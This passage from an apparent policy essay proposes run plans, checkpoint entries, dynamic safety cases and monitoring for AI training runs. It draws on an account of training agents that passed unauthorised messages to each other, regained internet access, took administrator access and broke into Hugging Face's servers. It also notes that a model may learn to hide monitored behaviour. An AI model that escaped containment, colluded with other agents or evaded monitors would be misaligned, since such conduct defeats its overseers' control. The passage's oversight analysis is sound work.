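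The restart conditions matter most. In early July OpenAI treated the problem mainly as an infrastructure fault and repaired it. But the agents had trained while the message board and the internet connection existed, and they soon found another way to communicate. A better restart condition would have required OpenAI to test whether the latest checkpoint still tried to cross the boundary.

OpenAI later used software to review the written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the prototype. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during the run. The company measured this only after the incident, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. The same check in June would probably have caught less, but even a rough count would have given staff a trend to explain before they resumed testing.

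### Proposals, and what has changed since

Under California's SB 53, large developers already send the state summaries of risk from internal use, usually every three months. The Hugging Face break-in ended 62 days after the first note on 12 May, so a similar sequence of events could begin and end between two summaries.

It is also unclear whether a test during training counts as internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

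Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, compared public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found another weakness. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026), the documents name nobody as responsible for the internal-use assessments or the quarterly summaries. They identify a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit ends, but not one that can withdraw the approval. The companies may have assigned these jobs privately. If they haven't, an employee who sees something like the messages of late May may not know whom to tell.

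OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. In this part of post-training, the developer rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend:

- live monitoring that can alert someone and pause a run automatically
- storage for agent transcripts that nobody can edit afterwards
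- thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested.

The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by customers. They describe safety cases as "an aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before external release. This is the most substantial change so far, but OpenAI made it voluntarily, and outsiders cannot yet judge how demanding the reviews are.

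A safety case for training also needs a different main claim. The usual claim, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), is that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. For a training run, the developer has to argue that continuing is acceptably safe with the current model, tools and containment. An argument that holds in the first week could fail by the third because training changes the model.

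Governments have mostly offered advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. AISI wants to develop better practices with the companies. These practices could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not seek to make them compulsory.

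AISI had already changed its own practice after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations acted against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September. External evaluators therefore need a plan before each run as much as developers do.

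In the United States, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for incidents during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several that bear on the record:

- define each agent's intended scope of action
- start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk
- preserve the weights and the environment as far as an investigation needs them
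- check that monitoring, logging and shutdown controls work before restarting agents.

The last practice is close to what OpenAI needed on 7 July, except that it concerns the controls and not the model's behaviour.

Britain may add a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI minister has announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The events of May and June would be good examples of near misses. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in the UK's framework, and noted that the UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety.

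The EU Code's lighter tests come closest to a duty that applies during development. But the code is voluntary, and it is still disputed whether the AI Act covers models in testing.

### Dynamic safety cases and living PRAs

An ordinary safety case describes the evidence at the time of writing. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, December 2024) proposes a way to keep a safety case current, borrowing from methods for self-driving cars. The developer links a claim to a measured indicator and sets a limit for that indicator. Software checks the indicator, and if the indicator passes the limit, the claim loses its support and someone has to review the argument. The paper demonstrates the method on a safety case template for hacking capabilities.

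For the training of M1.1, one claim might be that agents in different runs work independently. The indicator would be the number of messages passed between runs, with a limit of zero. After a single message, the developer could no longer use the claim to justify continuing the training, even though the message wouldn't prove that the training was dangerous. The developer would also have to recheck every conclusion that depends on the claim, including any based on test scores that agents may have obtained with each other's help.

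Nuclear operators do something similar with a "living" probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which they update as the plant changes. They document it so that each part of the model corresponds to plant information or a stated assumption. Many also use a risk monitor, software that recalculates the plant's risk when equipment goes out of service. Under 10 CFR 50.65, US operators must assess and manage the increase in risk that maintenance may cause before they carry it out.

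Suppose the invented plant has two emergency generators that each fail to start in 1 case out of 10, and that it needs only one. While one of them is in repair, the core-damage frequency is:

0.05 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005 per year

During the repair, the yearly risk of core damage is 0.0005, ten times the normal 0.00005. If the repair takes a week, the chance of core damage during that week is about 1 in 100,000 (0.0005 × 7/365). The operator can accept this risk, shorten the repair, or wait until storms are less likely to cut the outside power.

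A risk monitor gives a new number at once because analysts have already modelled what happens when one generator is missing. A dynamic safety case can show that a claim has failed, but usually not how much the risk has risen. However, it can include claims that nobody knows how to quantify, such as the claim that staff would notice misbehaviour.

Neither method detects risks that its authors left out. If OpenAI had kept a dynamic safety case in May with no indicator for messages between agents, every indicator could have stayed within its limit while the message board grew. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be right.

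If a developer rewards a model for keeping a risk indicator low, the model may learn to hide the behaviour the indicator measures. OpenAI's guidelines therefore advise against giving automated graders access to a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

### A workable order of records

A full assessment every few days would be impractical, so the developer can spread the work over four documents. Software can fill in much of each one.

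| Document | When | What software can fill in | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing file of scenarios and methods | Kept for all runs and revised when a scenario or method changes | Test versions and links to earlier results | Which scenarios matter, and which to exclude |
| Run plan | Before each run | Starting checkpoint, tools, network permissions and shared services | Predicted capabilities, stopping conditions and restart conditions |
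| Checkpoint entry | At set intervals, and after any breach | Checkpoint hash, test scores, alerts and monitoring failures | Whether an alert was false, and why the run may continue |
| Full assessment | Before release | Lists of every run and exclusion | What the evidence shows, and whether to release the model |

M1's standing file already exists in effect. It contains scenario M1-S1, the incident data, the test network and the results of the 40 people without AI. The run plan for M1.1 can refer to all of these and might fit on one page:

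| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve M1's programming |
| Starting point | Checkpoint M1-c46 |
| Length | 20 days, with an entry every 5 days |
| Predicted capability | Similar to M1 on the network test, with fewer than 9 successes in 40 runs |
| Quick test at each checkpoint | 10 runs; 4 or more successes pause training until the developer has done 40 |
| Boundary | No internet access and no messages between runs; software stops training after any breach |
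| Monitoring | Training pauses if the monitor fails for 30 minutes |
| Who may restart | The head of safety, who does not manage the training team |
| Restart condition | The cause is known, and the latest checkpoint does not repeat the behaviour in a sealed copy of the environment |

The prediction is useful even when it is wrong. M1.1 succeeds in 11 of 40 runs, and a model with M1's 15% success rate would do at least that well only about 3% of the time. The developer would have to explain why training for programming had improved M1.1's hacking more than expected, and consider whether the next training run might do the same. Without a prediction, staff could look at the 11 successes and decide that they had expected a similar result.

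A checkpoint entry can be very short. On day 10 it might state that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 quick runs, and that the network blocked one attempt to download a package from an address outside the approved list. It might then state that the engineer on duty read the transcript, found that the package was an ordinary one the task needed, and let the run continue. The software supplies everything except the account of the engineer's review, which is the part an investigator would want most and should carry the engineer's name.

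OpenAI's experience on 27 June shows why. Its monitoring software worked, and responders found the cause of the alert. But the important things were their judgement that the evaluation could continue and whether the people who resumed testing in July knew the reasons for that judgement.

The developer shouldn't let the model in training write the judgements. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that when an AI agent submits code with its own explanation, human reviewers tend to accept the agent's stated intentions. Reviewers would likewise tend to accept a checkpoint entry that a model wrote about itself. The developer should also protect its logs from tampering. In July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an agent with that much access might be able to alter ordinary log files.

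### Cost, delay and gaps between checkpoints

Monitoring takes the most resources. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it requires about 20% more computing power during development, which is a lot for a company with a large training budget. The written record takes far less, since M1.1 needs 40 quick runs over 20 days, a page of planning and four short entries.

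Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a more general reason to keep such records light. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so he favours rough practices that companies adopt early and revise often, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

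This is a good argument for one-page plans over nuclear-style documentation of every run. It is weaker for containment, because a developer shouldn't learn by trial and error when its mistakes could harm another company. A rough prediction of M1.1's abilities is acceptable, but the rule on internet access should be strict from the first run.

Delay is the more serious objection. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. A pause can also hurt safety research by stopping the tests that would reveal a danger. OpenAI responded by moving its safety and alignment work to the more secure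 systems first.

Most of that delay came from rebuilding systems after an incident, not from documenting the work. Staff can write a run plan while they prepare the run and complete a checkpoint entry while training continues. The record delays training only when a stopping condition is met.

Some of those stops will be false alarms. If M1.1 were no better than M1, each quick test would still have about a 5% chance of producing four or more successes, so the chance of at least one false alarm in four tests would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Each false alarm requires 40 more runs, which the developer can probably do in a day or two.

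Missed increases are a bigger weakness. At M1.1's final success rate of 27.5%, a quick test would trigger a pause in training only about 29% of the time, though it would detect a jump to 60% about 95% of the time. Checkpoint entries can therefore reveal large, unexpected increases, but they can't replace the full assessment.

A company that fears its competitors also has an incentive to set conditions for pausing that will never be met. M1's developer, for example, could require 9 successes in 10 runs before it paused. A dated plan doesn't prevent this, but it lets an outside evaluator read the condition and raise objections before the training run begins. Without a common minimum, careful companies will still pause more often than careless ones.

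Things can also go wrong between entries. In July, agents took about three days to go from regaining internet access to running commands on Hugging Face's servers. There is a 40% chance that a given three-day period contains no entry if entries are made every five days. Daily entries would ensure that every such period contained one, but staff would soon fill them in without thinking.

Live monitoring is a better answer. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this same behaviour, so it shows little about how well the system would detect something new. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe a related problem, in which a monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour to a new model until someone updates them.

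The speed of the response matters too. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Agents can do a great deal in that hour. On the message board in July, one agent told another to go ahead with an unauthorised action and gave it six minutes. Software should stop a run immediately if an agent crosses one of the few boundaries that no agent has a good reason to cross, and people should decide only whether to restart it.
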